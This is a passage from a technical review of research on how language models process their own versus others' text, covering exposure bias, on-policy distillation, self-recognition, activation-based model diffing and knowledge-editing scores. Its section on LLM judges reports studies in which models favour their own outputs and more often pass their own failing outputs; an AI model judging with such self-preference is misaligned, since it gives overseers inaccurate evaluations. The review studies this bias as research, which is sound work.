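ε(l) = (1/l) Σ_{t≤l} average of D_t over prefixes x_<t written by o

The accumulated regret is the total error on the model's own text:

R(l) = Σ_{t≤l} average of D_t over prefixes x_<t written by p

If the model's history made no difference, R(l) would equal l·ε(l). The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which it is larger:

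ExAccErr(l) = 100% × [R(l) − l·ε(l)] / [l·ε(l)]

For example, if the average error ε(l) is 0.5 nats per token, the expected total l·ε(l) over 100 tokens is 50 nats. If the regret R(l) is 60 nats, the excess is 20%. By the chain rule, l·ε(l) is the divergence from the oracle's distribution over texts to the model's, but R(l) isn't a divergence between these distributions because its prefixes come from the model.

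Arora and colleagues borrow two limits from imitation learning:

l·ε(l) ≤ R(l) ≤ l²·ε(l)

Each error spoils everything after it at the upper limit, while errors don't accumulate at the lower limit. A model that does better on its own text, like ScratchGAN, could fall below the lower limit.

The model tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the oracle was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The tested model received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and continued each passage up to a total of 512 tokens.

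| How the program picked tokens | Excess accumulated error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (looks for the most probable text) | 69.7% | 81% |
| Always the most probable token | 61.0% | 90% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39.4% | 19% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 16% |

The excess grew almost in proportion to length. The weights, and therefore ε, are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the text each method produced. The methods that avoid unlikely tokens did worst because they often made the model repeat itself. In one example, it wrote the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over.

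Arora and colleagues describe the total error as growing nearly quadratically. The curve does have that shape, but the totals are still close to the lower limit. If the table refers to the full 512 tokens, R(l)/ε(l) is about 714 for sampling at temperature 1, compared with a lower limit of 512, where errors don't accumulate, and an upper limit of 262,144.

They also compared regret with log perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts given text. As the length varied, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on the oracle's text but only 0.40 with the regret per token. So a model's score under teacher forcing was a poor indicator of how far it had drifted in free generation.

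### How the studies fit together

He et al. found an effect of 1% to 3% using EB-C, while Arora et al. found 25% to 70% using the excess accumulated error. The two measures are almost the same. Both divide the error on the model's own text by the error on reference text, but EB-C does so at a single position and the excess accumulated error does so over a whole passage.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in text length. If the excess under ordinary sampling rises evenly and averages 39.4% over 512 tokens, it averages only about 5% over the first 60 and reaches about 9% at the 60th. Results in He et al. varied by about one percentage point between runs, which could have hidden a slow rise, though probably not one that reached 9%.

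The choice of reference model probably explains much of the remaining difference between the results. In He and colleagues' test, the smaller model had learned from text that the reference model wrote. Arora and colleagues' oracle had been trained further on Wikipedia, but the GPT-2 model they tested had not. When GPT-2 continued an article in the style of a blog post, the two models' predictions would diverge even if the text was good. The studies also measure distance differently. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which one model assigns almost no probability can dominate the total, whereas Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2.

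Arora and colleagues' experiment can also be read more simply as model diffing, with GPT-2 as the base model and the oracle, which was fine-tuned from it, as the edited model. Their predictions differed 25% to 70% more on text the base model wrote than on text the oracle wrote, even though neither model's weights changed.

Later work on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model, supports both sides. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) found that the difference between a student's accumulated error on its own text and on given text grew with length. In *DistillLens* (2026), Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues trained a student only on fixed text, to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its output. This reduced the student's excess accumulated error, measured with the teacher as the oracle. Schmidt's view predicts that a better fit on given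 text will also reduce the drift, as it did here.

### A teacher model reads a student's text

Many developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher makes its own prediction at every position in it. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. This helps the student because it trains on the kind of text it actually produces. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), students reached higher accuracy after training on their own prefixes than after the same number of steps on the teacher's. But the answers are off-policy for the teacher, just as a base model's answers are off-policy for an edited model that processes them.

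Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ADWIN*, had a teacher read 2,048 student answers. The teacher's predictions became less certain at later positions, which they call a reversed exposure bias. They also measured the share of answers whose tokens had all been among the teacher's most probable so far, and this share soon collapsed. The collapse is weak evidence of drift, because the share can only fall. If every token had a 99% chance of qualifying, fewer than 1% of answers would still qualify after 500 tokens. The growing uncertainty is better evidence, but they measured it only on the student's text, and some of it might also occur when the teacher reads its own answers.

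In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a student model and a teacher model continue from each other's partial answers to a set of maths problems. Alone, the student solved 73.8% of the problems and the teacher solved 85.8%. The teacher became less accurate as it received more of the student's answer, while the student became more accurate as it received more of the teacher's. The teacher's accuracy would fall even if continuing another model's text didn't disturb it, because a teacher that receives the student's complete answer has nothing left to write, so its accuracy has to equal the student's.

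The two models' predictions also differed most at the start of the student's answers and became more similar later on, even though the teacher's accuracy fell with longer prefixes. This can happen if an early wrong step leads both models to predict the same wrong continuation. A small difference between two models late in a text therefore doesn't mean that earlier errors in the text have had no effect on their predictions.

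*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating unfamiliar text from bad text. The teacher and student have the same weights, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a reference solution. The researchers cut off the student's answers at various lengths and had the teacher finish them. As the prefix grew, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly if the student's full answer had been wrong, despite the extra information, but stayed stable or improved if it had been right. The teacher's average uncertainty was almost the same on both kinds of answer at first, but later became higher on the wrong ones.

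These results fit Schmidt's prediction that the content of a text matters more than its author. They are not conclusive, because wrong answers are more common on hard problems, where a teacher may be less certain anyway. A longer piece of a wrong answer is also more likely to include the mistake.

*Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) reports that a teacher's uncertainty generally falls again once the teacher starts writing its own continuation of a student's text. This resembles the recovery that He and colleagues saw after shuffled prefixes.

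Teachers closely related to the student seem to be affected less. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the temperature at which each teacher's average uncertainty on the student's text matched the student's own. A version of the student trained further with reinforcement learning matched at 0.98, almost the normal setting of 1. Two other teachers were less certain than the student and needed temperatures of about 0.88 and 0.79. This is encouraging for model diffing, which usually compares a model with one derived from it. But equal average uncertainty doesn't mean equal predictions, and training a model to refuse may change its response to harmful text much more than training it to solve problems does.

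### Fixed text can show the opposite trend

*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student model's uncertainty on its own text rose sharply during training. But when earlier and later versions of the student read the same fixed text, taken from one stage of training, uncertainty fell from 4.99 to 3.99 nats, equivalent to a drop from about 146 equally likely tokens to 54. The student had become more certain about any given text but had started to write text that was harder to predict. The teacher was also less certain on this degraded text than on the student's coherent early answers.

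The text can also become outdated during training. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) tracked a student's predictions on answers the student had written before training. After 40 training steps, its average divergence from the teacher on these answers had fallen from 0.774 to 0.448. The improvement was real, but it came increasingly from situations the student was less likely to reach, since 99% of the sampled prefixes had become less likely.

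### From outputs to activations

Apart from the two experiments on recurrent networks, all of these studies measured probabilities or the quality of the output. Activations can change without affecting either. The next-token probabilities depend directly only on the top layer's activation at one position, and different activations there can give the same probabilities. The small effects that He and colleagues found therefore don't show that the activations changed only slightly. When E reads B's advice on embezzlement, it might predict the next word well while its middle layers represent the text as something E would not have written. A probe on those layers could detect this even though the output would not show it.

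It is safer to infer a changed internal state from a changed prediction than the reverse, because a model's history can change its prediction only by changing its top-layer activation. Wang and colleagues' teacher must therefore have been in different states on right and wrong answers at the positions where its uncertainty differed. But that difference could come from the mistakes themselves rather than from the text being off-policy. A model should be in a different state after reading a mistake than after reading a correct step, and its state after the mistake would be the same if it had written the mistake itself.

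It's also unclear whether results from older models apply to current chat models. GPT-2 and the transformers studied by He and colleagues were trained only on text they were given, so their own output was unfamiliar to them. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, as ScratchGAN's training did. After enough of it, the less familiar text may be an answer someone else wrote in the model's turn, which is what teacher forcing often supplies. ScratchGAN predicted better after its own text, which suggests that the bias can reverse in this way, but it was a small model trained with a different method.

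The most useful lesson for activation comparisons is probably to match texts on length and quality as well as content. Otherwise, E's activations could differ between its own answer and B's just because B's answer is longer, more repetitive or wrong.

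## Do models process their own text differently from other text?

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens, so it can respond differently to its own text only if that text has properties the network can detect. It probably does, because a chat model's answers follow stylistic habits from its training and consist mostly of words to which the model assigned a high probability. If the network responds strongly to these properties, even a fluent and correct answer by another writer could put it in a state that wouldn't occur in free generation.

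### Five models and one another's answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a response in the entropy of a model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and log n if n tokens are equally likely. It differs from surprise, S = −log p(w), which depends on the token w that comes next. A confident prediction has low entropy, but the surprise is high if a different token follows.

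The chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" Each model then processed all five sets of answers, placed in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If one model had written more predictable text than the others, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. If each model's lowest value had fallen on a random set of answers, the chance of all five falling on the model's own answers would have been 1 in 3,125.

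The effect is modest. For models of about 70 billion parameters, average entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text than on the other models' text. By comparison, Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats (equivalent to nearly six equally likely tokens) on web text without chat markers. Medians and averages aren't directly comparable, but most of this gap evidently comes from something other than authorship. Format explains part of it, since Llama's entropy was higher when the same answers appeared in the user's turn or without any markers. Its own answers still had the lowest entropy in each format.

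The Llama base model processed the same answers and showed almost no gap between its chat version's answers and the other models' answers. So the chat version's answers aren't unusually predictable for every Llama model. If a researcher subtracts one model's results from the other's, the difference will depend on which model wrote the text. But the base model hadn't written any of these answers, so this test doesn't show how it responds to its own output.

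### Size, training and personas

A test on OLMo 3 32B fills that gap. The developers published a checkpoint after each stage of its training, and Asvin G. and Lindsey had each checkpoint read its own output and the answers from the five models. The table shows its entropy on its own text compared with the others' text:

| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without markers |
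|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same | About the same |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After preference training | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a somewhat wider gap | Lower, with the largest widening |

The gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training extended it to other formats. Both stages used off-policy text, so the gap can arise without reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't have a complete explanation, but they suggest that the effect may strengthen itself. In their account, training on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident there, so its own text contains fewer surprising tokens, and a run of unsurprising tokens makes it more confident still.

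The gap also grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, some of which had slightly higher entropy on their own text. This is encouraging for experiments on small models such as Gemma 2 2B, but their results may not show how large an off-policy artifact would be in a bigger model. The comparison across sizes is imperfect because the other text came from the same five large models in every size class, so for a small model it differed from the model's own text in quality as well as authorship.

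Instructions also affect how a model processes its own text. Each of the five models still had its lowest entropy on its own text when told to play a pirate or a scientist. In a second test, Llama wrote text under one of eight personas, then read it under the same persona or a different one. Entropy was lowest when the personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

A model can therefore assign lower probability to its own text when the instructions that produced it are missing. In a follow-up paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Asvin G. had Llama play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, each answering a question about looking at the stars. Llama then processed each answer by teacher forcing, once with the original instructions and once with "You are a helpful assistant". With the wrong instructions, average surprise was two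 to three times as high over the first 20 tokens, and the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. These are running averages from the start of the answer, so the surprise at individual tokens must have converged faster than the averages did. Recording activations on saved answers without the original system prompt would introduce this kind of off-policy artifact, mostly near the start of each answer.

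### Own text or unsurprising text

The gap in entropy might have little to do with authorship. When a model samples at temperature 1, the average surprise of its tokens equals the average entropy of its predictions. When it reads another writer's text, the surprise is usually higher than the entropy. A network that tracks this excess, S − H, would respond to most text by other writers, but also to an unlikely word that the model had sampled itself.

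Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the effect of surprise one token at a time. They took a fixed context in which the model's prediction had entropy H, appended a token from one of 20 ranks in that prediction, and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. The relative change was roughly linear in the relative excess surprise:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The sensitivity a was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model at the start of an answer. In all three cases, a surprising token made the next prediction less certain, so the model already responds this way before chat-tuning. The constant β, which is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected, was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format.

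That drop may reflect a special mode for writing answers. It may also arise because the researchers ended all the chat contexts where the answer begins, and the first word of an answer often determines how the sentence will continue. Testing tokens in the middle of an answer would help distinguish these explanations.

Text by someone else can also make a model more certain. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) and a later account of the same work, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), measure certainty with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens. Chat-tuning typically reduces it by a factor of two to five, and near the start of an answer it can fall from 12 to 1.2. The researchers then inserted words from a small chat model into a 70-billion-parameter base model's text, as Fei and colleagues had done.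 A short opening in the style of a chat assistant was enough to make the base model's branching factor drop quickly, even though the chat model had supplied the decisive words.

Low entropy therefore doesn't show that a model wrote the text. The five-model test rules out the possibility that some texts are more predictable for every model, but it doesn't separate a model's own text from other text that is equally predictable to that model. To do that, researchers would need answers by other writers with the same average surprisal under the model as its own answers.

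### The directions that represent uncertainty

Entropy is a property of the output, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also looked for it in the activations. They studied eight features of Llama 3.1 70B, including the entropy of the current prediction, the surprise of the token just read, and running averages of both. For each feature, they recorded the activation at layer 21 of 80 at many positions and sorted the positions into bins by the feature's value. They then averaged the activations in each bin k to get its centroid, c_k. The centroids formed a curve ordered from low to high values, which shows how the activation changes as the feature increases.

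To compare two curves, they subtracted the average centroid c̄ from each and computed the cosine similarity at matching values of the feature:

similarity = average over k of cos(c_k^(1) − c̄^(1), c_k^(2) − c̄^(2))

They did this for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text, and the chat model on answers it had written in the chat format. The table compares the chat model with the base model on web text:

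| Text the chat model read | Cosine similarity to the base model on web text |
|---|---|
| The same kind of web text | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven features, 0.07 for the eighth |
| Its own answers | −0.06 to −0.38 for all eight |

The eighth feature is the entropy of the prediction before the token just read. For the other features, the chat model represented uncertainty in much the same directions as the base model on web text, but in different directions on its own answers. A researcher who compared the models only on web text might therefore conclude that post-training had changed these representations very little.

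The second row changes the model, the format, the kind of text and the writer at once. To isolate the effect of the writer, Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a control with only the chat model. The model processed conversations in the same format, with assistant turns written either by itself or by Qwen 2.5 3B. The directions on the two kinds of turns differed nearly as much as in the original comparison. This is the best evidence so far of an off-policy artifact inside a current model.

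But the replacement text came from a model less than a twentieth of Llama's size. It probably differed from Llama's text in quality, length and detail, and was almost certainly less predictable for Llama. A model responding to any of these differences would give the same result. Turns by Qwen 2.5 72B, selected to be as predictable for Llama as Llama's own turns, would be a much better control.

The method of comparison may also explain part of the result. Suppose that entropy moves the activation along the same straight line on both kinds of text, but the bins average 0.3 nats for the model's own answers and 2 nats for web text. An entropy of 0.6 nats is above the first average and below the second, so after each curve's average is subtracted, the two vectors point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1, even though the representation is identical. At 0.1 nats, which is below both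 averages, the cosine is +1. If each curve has its own average subtracted, then, a mean cosine near or below zero doesn't prove that the directions differ. The ranges did differ, since the entropy bins for the chat model's own answers ended at 0.93 nats, about half the median on web text. It would be safer to compare how the activation changes on each curve as entropy rises over a range that both share.

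### Two figures for the shape of the curves

Asvin G. and Lindsey also compared the shapes of the curves using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how closely the pattern of similarities among the points in one set matches the pattern in another. Rotating either set doesn't change the score, and a score of 1 means the patterns are identical except for overall scale.

The paper's main text and appendix give different results. In a passage about all 80 layers, the main text reports values of 0.2 to 0.5 for the base model against the chat model on its own answers, and describes the shapes as partly preserved. The appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight features at layer 21 alone. The other two are the entropy of the prediction before the token just read (0.16) and the surprise of the token before that (0.23). The main text's lower figures could be averages that include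 layers where the shapes match less well. But the appendix also reports that the chat model's curves on web text and on its own answers keep a similar shape across all layers, which makes the low range harder to explain.

How much of the shape remains is therefore uncertain. A high score is also fairly weak evidence, because two sets of points that each follow a smooth curve in order will often have similar patterns even if the network computes the two sets differently.

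### Does web text hide what post-training changed?

The centroid analysis would support this conclusion more strongly if its three conditions had included running the base model on the chat model's answers. If the base model's directions changed in the same way on those answers, the change would be an effect of the text, and comparing the models on web text would have missed nothing about post-training. The entropy test did include the base model on those answers and found no special response to them, but it measured only the output, so it can't show whether the directions changed.

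The eight features are also a narrow sample, because they all concern entropy and surprise. Both depend directly on how predictable a text is, so these features are the most likely to change between familiar and unfamiliar text. A direction that represents harmful requests might be much more stable.

Steering experiments suggest that some of these directions affect the output more than others. Asvin G. and Lindsey moved the activations in layers 4 to 20 toward each of 20 entropy centroids from the model's own answers. The centroids spanned a range of 0.93 nats, but the entropy of the output changed by only 0.04 nats on chats and 0.06 on web text. The same test with surprise centroids, in layers 0 to 39, changed the output's entropy by roughly as much as the range of the bins. Moving toward low surprise made the model more certain, and toward high surprise less certain.

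The surprise steering covered more than twice as many layers as the entropy steering, so the difference between their effects may be smaller than it looks. Still, the surprise directions probably help make the model's predictions less certain when text is unexpected, while the entropy directions seem mostly to reflect that uncertainty. Even a direction with no effect on the output contributes to the difference between two models' activations.

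### Settling on a topic before the first word

Chat models also tend to settle on a topic before they start to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama's base and chat versions eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every prompt, the chat model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share of them were about the most common topic.

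The researchers then tested what happens when the text departs from that choice. They took the first few tokens of the chat model's own answer to a specific prompt, such as "Haggis is" for a request to describe haggis, and used them as a prefill after either that prompt or the open one. The same words were on-policy after the request about haggis and mostly off-policy after the request for any food. The chat model wrote ten continuations in each condition. In all eight subjects, its average entropy over tokens 6 to 300 was higher after the open prompt. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a food narrowed what could follow.

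So a model can respond to text as unfamiliar even if the style is its own. The effect also extends beyond the supplied words, because the measurement covers text the model wrote freely afterwards. However, the averages don't show how long the effect lasted, and the open prompt might leave more room for different answers even after the topic is fixed. A prefill with the food that the chat model usually chooses would test this, because the extra uncertainty should largely disappear if a departure from the planned topic causes it.

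Suppose E's activations already encode a planned refusal by the last token of the embezzlement prompt. If E is then given B's advice, its later activations can reflect the mismatch between the planned refusal and the advice. B's activations contain no such mismatch, because the advice is its own. The difference between E's activations and B's would therefore include the mismatch, even at tokens that have nothing to do with crime.

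### Asking models what they wrote

Before these experiments, researchers had asked models directly to recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4 pairs of news summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them when asked to judge quality.

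Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation for that preference. They measured each answer's perplexity, the exponential of its average surprise, and found that most judges favoured answers with low perplexity. In four of the six models they could test, answers with the same perplexity advantage won about as often whether or not the judge had written them. They couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest preference for its own answers, because its probabilities weren't available.

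Other results suggest that models detect more than perplexity, so choosing texts with matching perplexity may not remove most of the off-policy artifact. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could tell its own text from human text. When shown one text at a time, it was right 57% to 66% of the time on three of four collections, while the base model was at chance on all four. Perplexity hardly predicted the chat model's answers (correlations were at most 0.16), and in most cases using perplexity alone would have been more accurate.

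The ability was also less specific than it first appeared. Llama often wrote longer texts than the other writers and used length as a cue. Once the researchers made the lengths equal, it could barely distinguish its own text from that of other chat models. Other studies found that a model's answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) reports that models asked to find their own answer tend to choose the best one. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models rarely claimed a text as their own, and their guesses about which of ten models had written it were close to random.

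A model's activations can contain information about whether it wrote a text, even when its answers don't show it. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B summarise news articles in one or two sentences, then read its own summaries and human ones. They averaged its activations over each summary and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds. They scored the probe and perplexity by how often each ranked a randomly chosen model summary above a randomly chosen human one, where 50% is chance. Without the prompt, the probe scored 99.2% and perplexity 47.9%. With the prompt, both scored over 99%.

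A probe that separates a model's text from human text may be detecting AI text in general. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes a detector based on the assumption that AI text and human text produce systematically different activations in a pretrained model, whichever AI wrote the text. Comparing a model's activations on its own answers and on web text therefore also includes this general difference between AI and human text.

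### A separate mechanism for explicit answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey offer a way to reconcile the results on perplexity. A model's implicit response to its own text, measured by entropy, may use different information from its answer when asked who wrote the text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama a question, telling it there was an even chance that someone else had written the start of its answer (a prefill), and then asked it to judge whether this had happened. Llama could often tell, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some newer models could too. To find out how Llama could tell, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the vectors that attention had stored for the user's prompt. For example, after Llama had answered "Think of a food" with a prefill about haggis, they substituted the vectors for "Describe haggis" before it made its judgment.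 In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama had originally given "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the replacement, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the reverse test, substituting the wrong prompt could make Llama judge that an answer it had written itself was prefilled. This happened in all eight subjects for at least one choice of when to make the replacement.

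The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before Llama analysed it. Llama therefore seems to compare its intended topic with the answer's topic only when it has to give a verdict. The researchers then split the effect of the replacement into the part along their entropy and surprise directions and the rest. The part along those directions left the verdict unchanged on its own, and the rest alone reproduced the full effect.

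The separation may not hold for every kind of question. In the follow-up paper, Asvin G. asked the same Llama model whether it had written a short summary. Without steering, it gave the answer "me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Strong steering toward low entropy raised both to about 0.99, and strong steering toward high entropy lowered both to about 0.05. Steering along entropy directions therefore changed how readily Llama claimed a text, but did not make it better at telling its own summaries from human ones. The effect came mainly from steering tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary, toward either low or high entropy, made Llama less likely to claim its own text.

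Llama also uses cues other than low surprise to recognize its own text. It predicts famous passages from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence with high certainty, yet almost never identifies them as its own writing.

Work on judges has also cast doubt on some of the evidence for self-preference and on the perplexity explanation. A weak judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports that only 51% of earlier examples remained statistically significant after accounting for this. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), changing only the label that named the writer shifted a judge's scores of the same text, which the text's perplexity can't explain.

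Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, counted how often judges passed outputs that had failed a requirement. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, judges made this mistake more often for their own outputs on two of three benchmarks, by 48% on a coding benchmark and 3% on a medical one. On the coding benchmark, the bias was limited to outputs that the judge recognised as its own. These results suggest that matching texts on perplexity wouldn't remove every effect of authorship, though they concern verdicts and don't show how activations differ.

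### Activations during another model's answer

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, provide independent evidence from activations that don't specifically represent uncertainty. They asked Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3 7B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. At each token of the answers, they used CKA to test whether captions of similar images produced similar activations in the final layer. They measured the similarity of the images with a separate vision model, the only model that received them.

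On Qwen's own answers, the score rose and fell in recognisable phases as Qwen repeated the prompt, recalled information and described the scene. These phases disappeared when the other model processed the same answers, so the text alone doesn't produce them. A researcher who looked for them only in text the model didn't write would miss them.

But a model's own text did not always give the best representation. OLMo's activations matched the images better when it read Qwen's answers than when it read its own. When Qwen read OLMo's answers, the match improved at first and then got worse. In one of these answers, OLMo placed a power station in Canada, although it is in Dublin. The decline may therefore come from errors in the text, which would fit Schmidt's view that content matters more than authorship. The two results are compatible, because authorship can affect how a representation develops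 over an answer even if the representation's final quality depends mostly on content.

In nearly all of these experiments, the other text came from people or from unrelated models. A model may process text from a closely related model much more like its own, since Llama was about as likely to claim authorship of its base model's summaries as of its own. This similarity is harder to assume after refusal training, which changes the first few words of the answer, where the wrong persona also increased surprisal the most.

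## Do differences found on given text appear when the model generates?

An activation difference may be free of off-policy artifacts and still have no effect on what either model writes. Knowledge editing is the easiest place to check whether differences on given text predict behaviour, because each edit is intended only to change the model's answer to a particular question.

### Correcting the model at every token

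Researchers have usually scored both the new answer and unrelated facts by the share of supplied tokens that were the model's top choice. The model receives the correct first token before it predicts the second, even if its own first choice was wrong.

Take the question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and treat each word as one token. Suppose the edit has failed:

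| Answer so far, as supplied | Model's top choice | Correct token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Albert | Wilhelm |
| Wilhelm | Conrad | Conrad |
| Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen |

Teacher forcing gives this failed edit a score of two thirds. In free generation, the model would receive its own output "Albert" as input, probably continue with "Einstein", and score zero.

Suppose that across many questions with three-token answers, the first token is correct 40% of the time, and each later token is correct 95% of the time when the tokens before it are correct. The teacher-forced score is (0.40 + 0.95 + 0.95)/3 ≈ 77%. But a model that always takes its most probable token writes the whole answer correctly only 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 36% of the time. If the first token were correct only 5% of the time, as it might be without any edit, the teacher-forced score would still be 65%, but the model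 would generate the whole answer correctly only about 4.5% of the time.

The single pass can also give a stricter score, which accepts an answer only if every token is the model's top choice given the tokens before it. A model that always takes its top choice would write any answer that passes this test. So the inflation comes from giving credit for tokens that follow a correction. But the stricter score rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. When Liu and colleagues applied it to an unedited Llama 3 model, only 0.5% of answers passed, even among questions where the model's own answer agreed with the reference.

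### Near-perfect edits that failed in use

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such scoring matters. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing collections and applied six editing methods to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They edited only facts that the model had got wrong, and started each edit from the original model. On average, the edits succeeded 95.6% of the time under the usual scoring but 38.9% under a more realistic test. The average also fell on two older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

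The realistic test differed from the usual one in four ways. It put an instruction before the question, let the model generate freely, let the model decide when to stop, and had another language model grade the answer. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues ran five of the methods on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. The table averages their results over the five methods, and each row adds one change to the row above:

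| How the edit was scored | Question alone | Instruction, then question |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 97.1% | 80.5% |
| Free generation, cut off at the length of the correct answer | 93.1% | 61.3% |
| Graded by a language model | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| Not cut off | 29.8% | 34.4% |

Teacher forcing added only 4 points when the test used the same prompt as the edit, but 19 points when an instruction came first. As expected from the three-token example, teacher forcing masks few errors when the model gets the first token right, and more when a change in the prompt makes the edit less reliable.

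Without the instruction, cutting off the output hid far more failures than teacher forcing did. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model answered "April 1st" and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The grader had instructions to mark a correct answer wrong if the model kept repeating it, so part of the drop comes from damage to the model's ability to stop, not from a missing fact. Teacher forcing can't detect this damage either, because the supplied text ends where the answer does.

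One method, GRACE, leaves the model's original weights unchanged and stores its corrections separately. With the instruction, it scored 41.2% under teacher forcing and 3.6% in free generation. Unedited Llama 3 models score about 40% on similar questions under teacher forcing, so the instruction probably prevented most of GRACE's corrections from taking effect.

### Subtracting the unedited model's score

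The high score of an unedited model suggests a remedy, which is to subtract it. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored an unedited Llama 3 8B and three edited versions both ways on 1,000 ZsRE facts. The gains in the table are the differences from the unedited model:

| Model | Teacher forcing | Free generation | Gain, teacher forcing | Gain, free generation |
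|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | | |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 47.9 | 54.4 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 44.1 | 40.4 |

Teacher forcing overstated every model's performance, but it didn't consistently overstate the gain from editing. For two of the three methods, the gain was larger in free generation. This is encouraging for model diffing, which also subtracts one model from another on the same text.

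However, subtraction can't correct every error. In practice, developers would make many edits to one model, and these interfere with one another. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate in Yang and colleagues' realistic test was only about 9%. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, therefore scored each method both ways after making all the edits in a dataset one by one. Their own method, GLIME, also trains on general preference data and repeats some earlier edits. These are the results for the edited facts in MQuAKE, a benchmark for editing:

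| Model and method | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GLIME | 95.8% | 77.2% |

On Qwen, AlphaEdit scored 2.8 points higher than GLIME under teacher forcing but 57 points lower in free generation, so the teacher-forced scores ranked the two methods wrongly. Subtracting the unedited model's score would not change these gaps, because both methods started from the same model.

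A few scores were higher in free generation than under teacher forcing. On paraphrased questions, for example, GLIME on Qwen scored 71.6% under teacher forcing and 81.2% in free generation. This would be impossible if both tests required the same tokens in the same order, because a model that writes the whole answer correctly also gets every token right under teacher forcing. Some answers must have counted as correct in free generation but lost marks under teacher forcing, perhaps because the correct words came later in the output.

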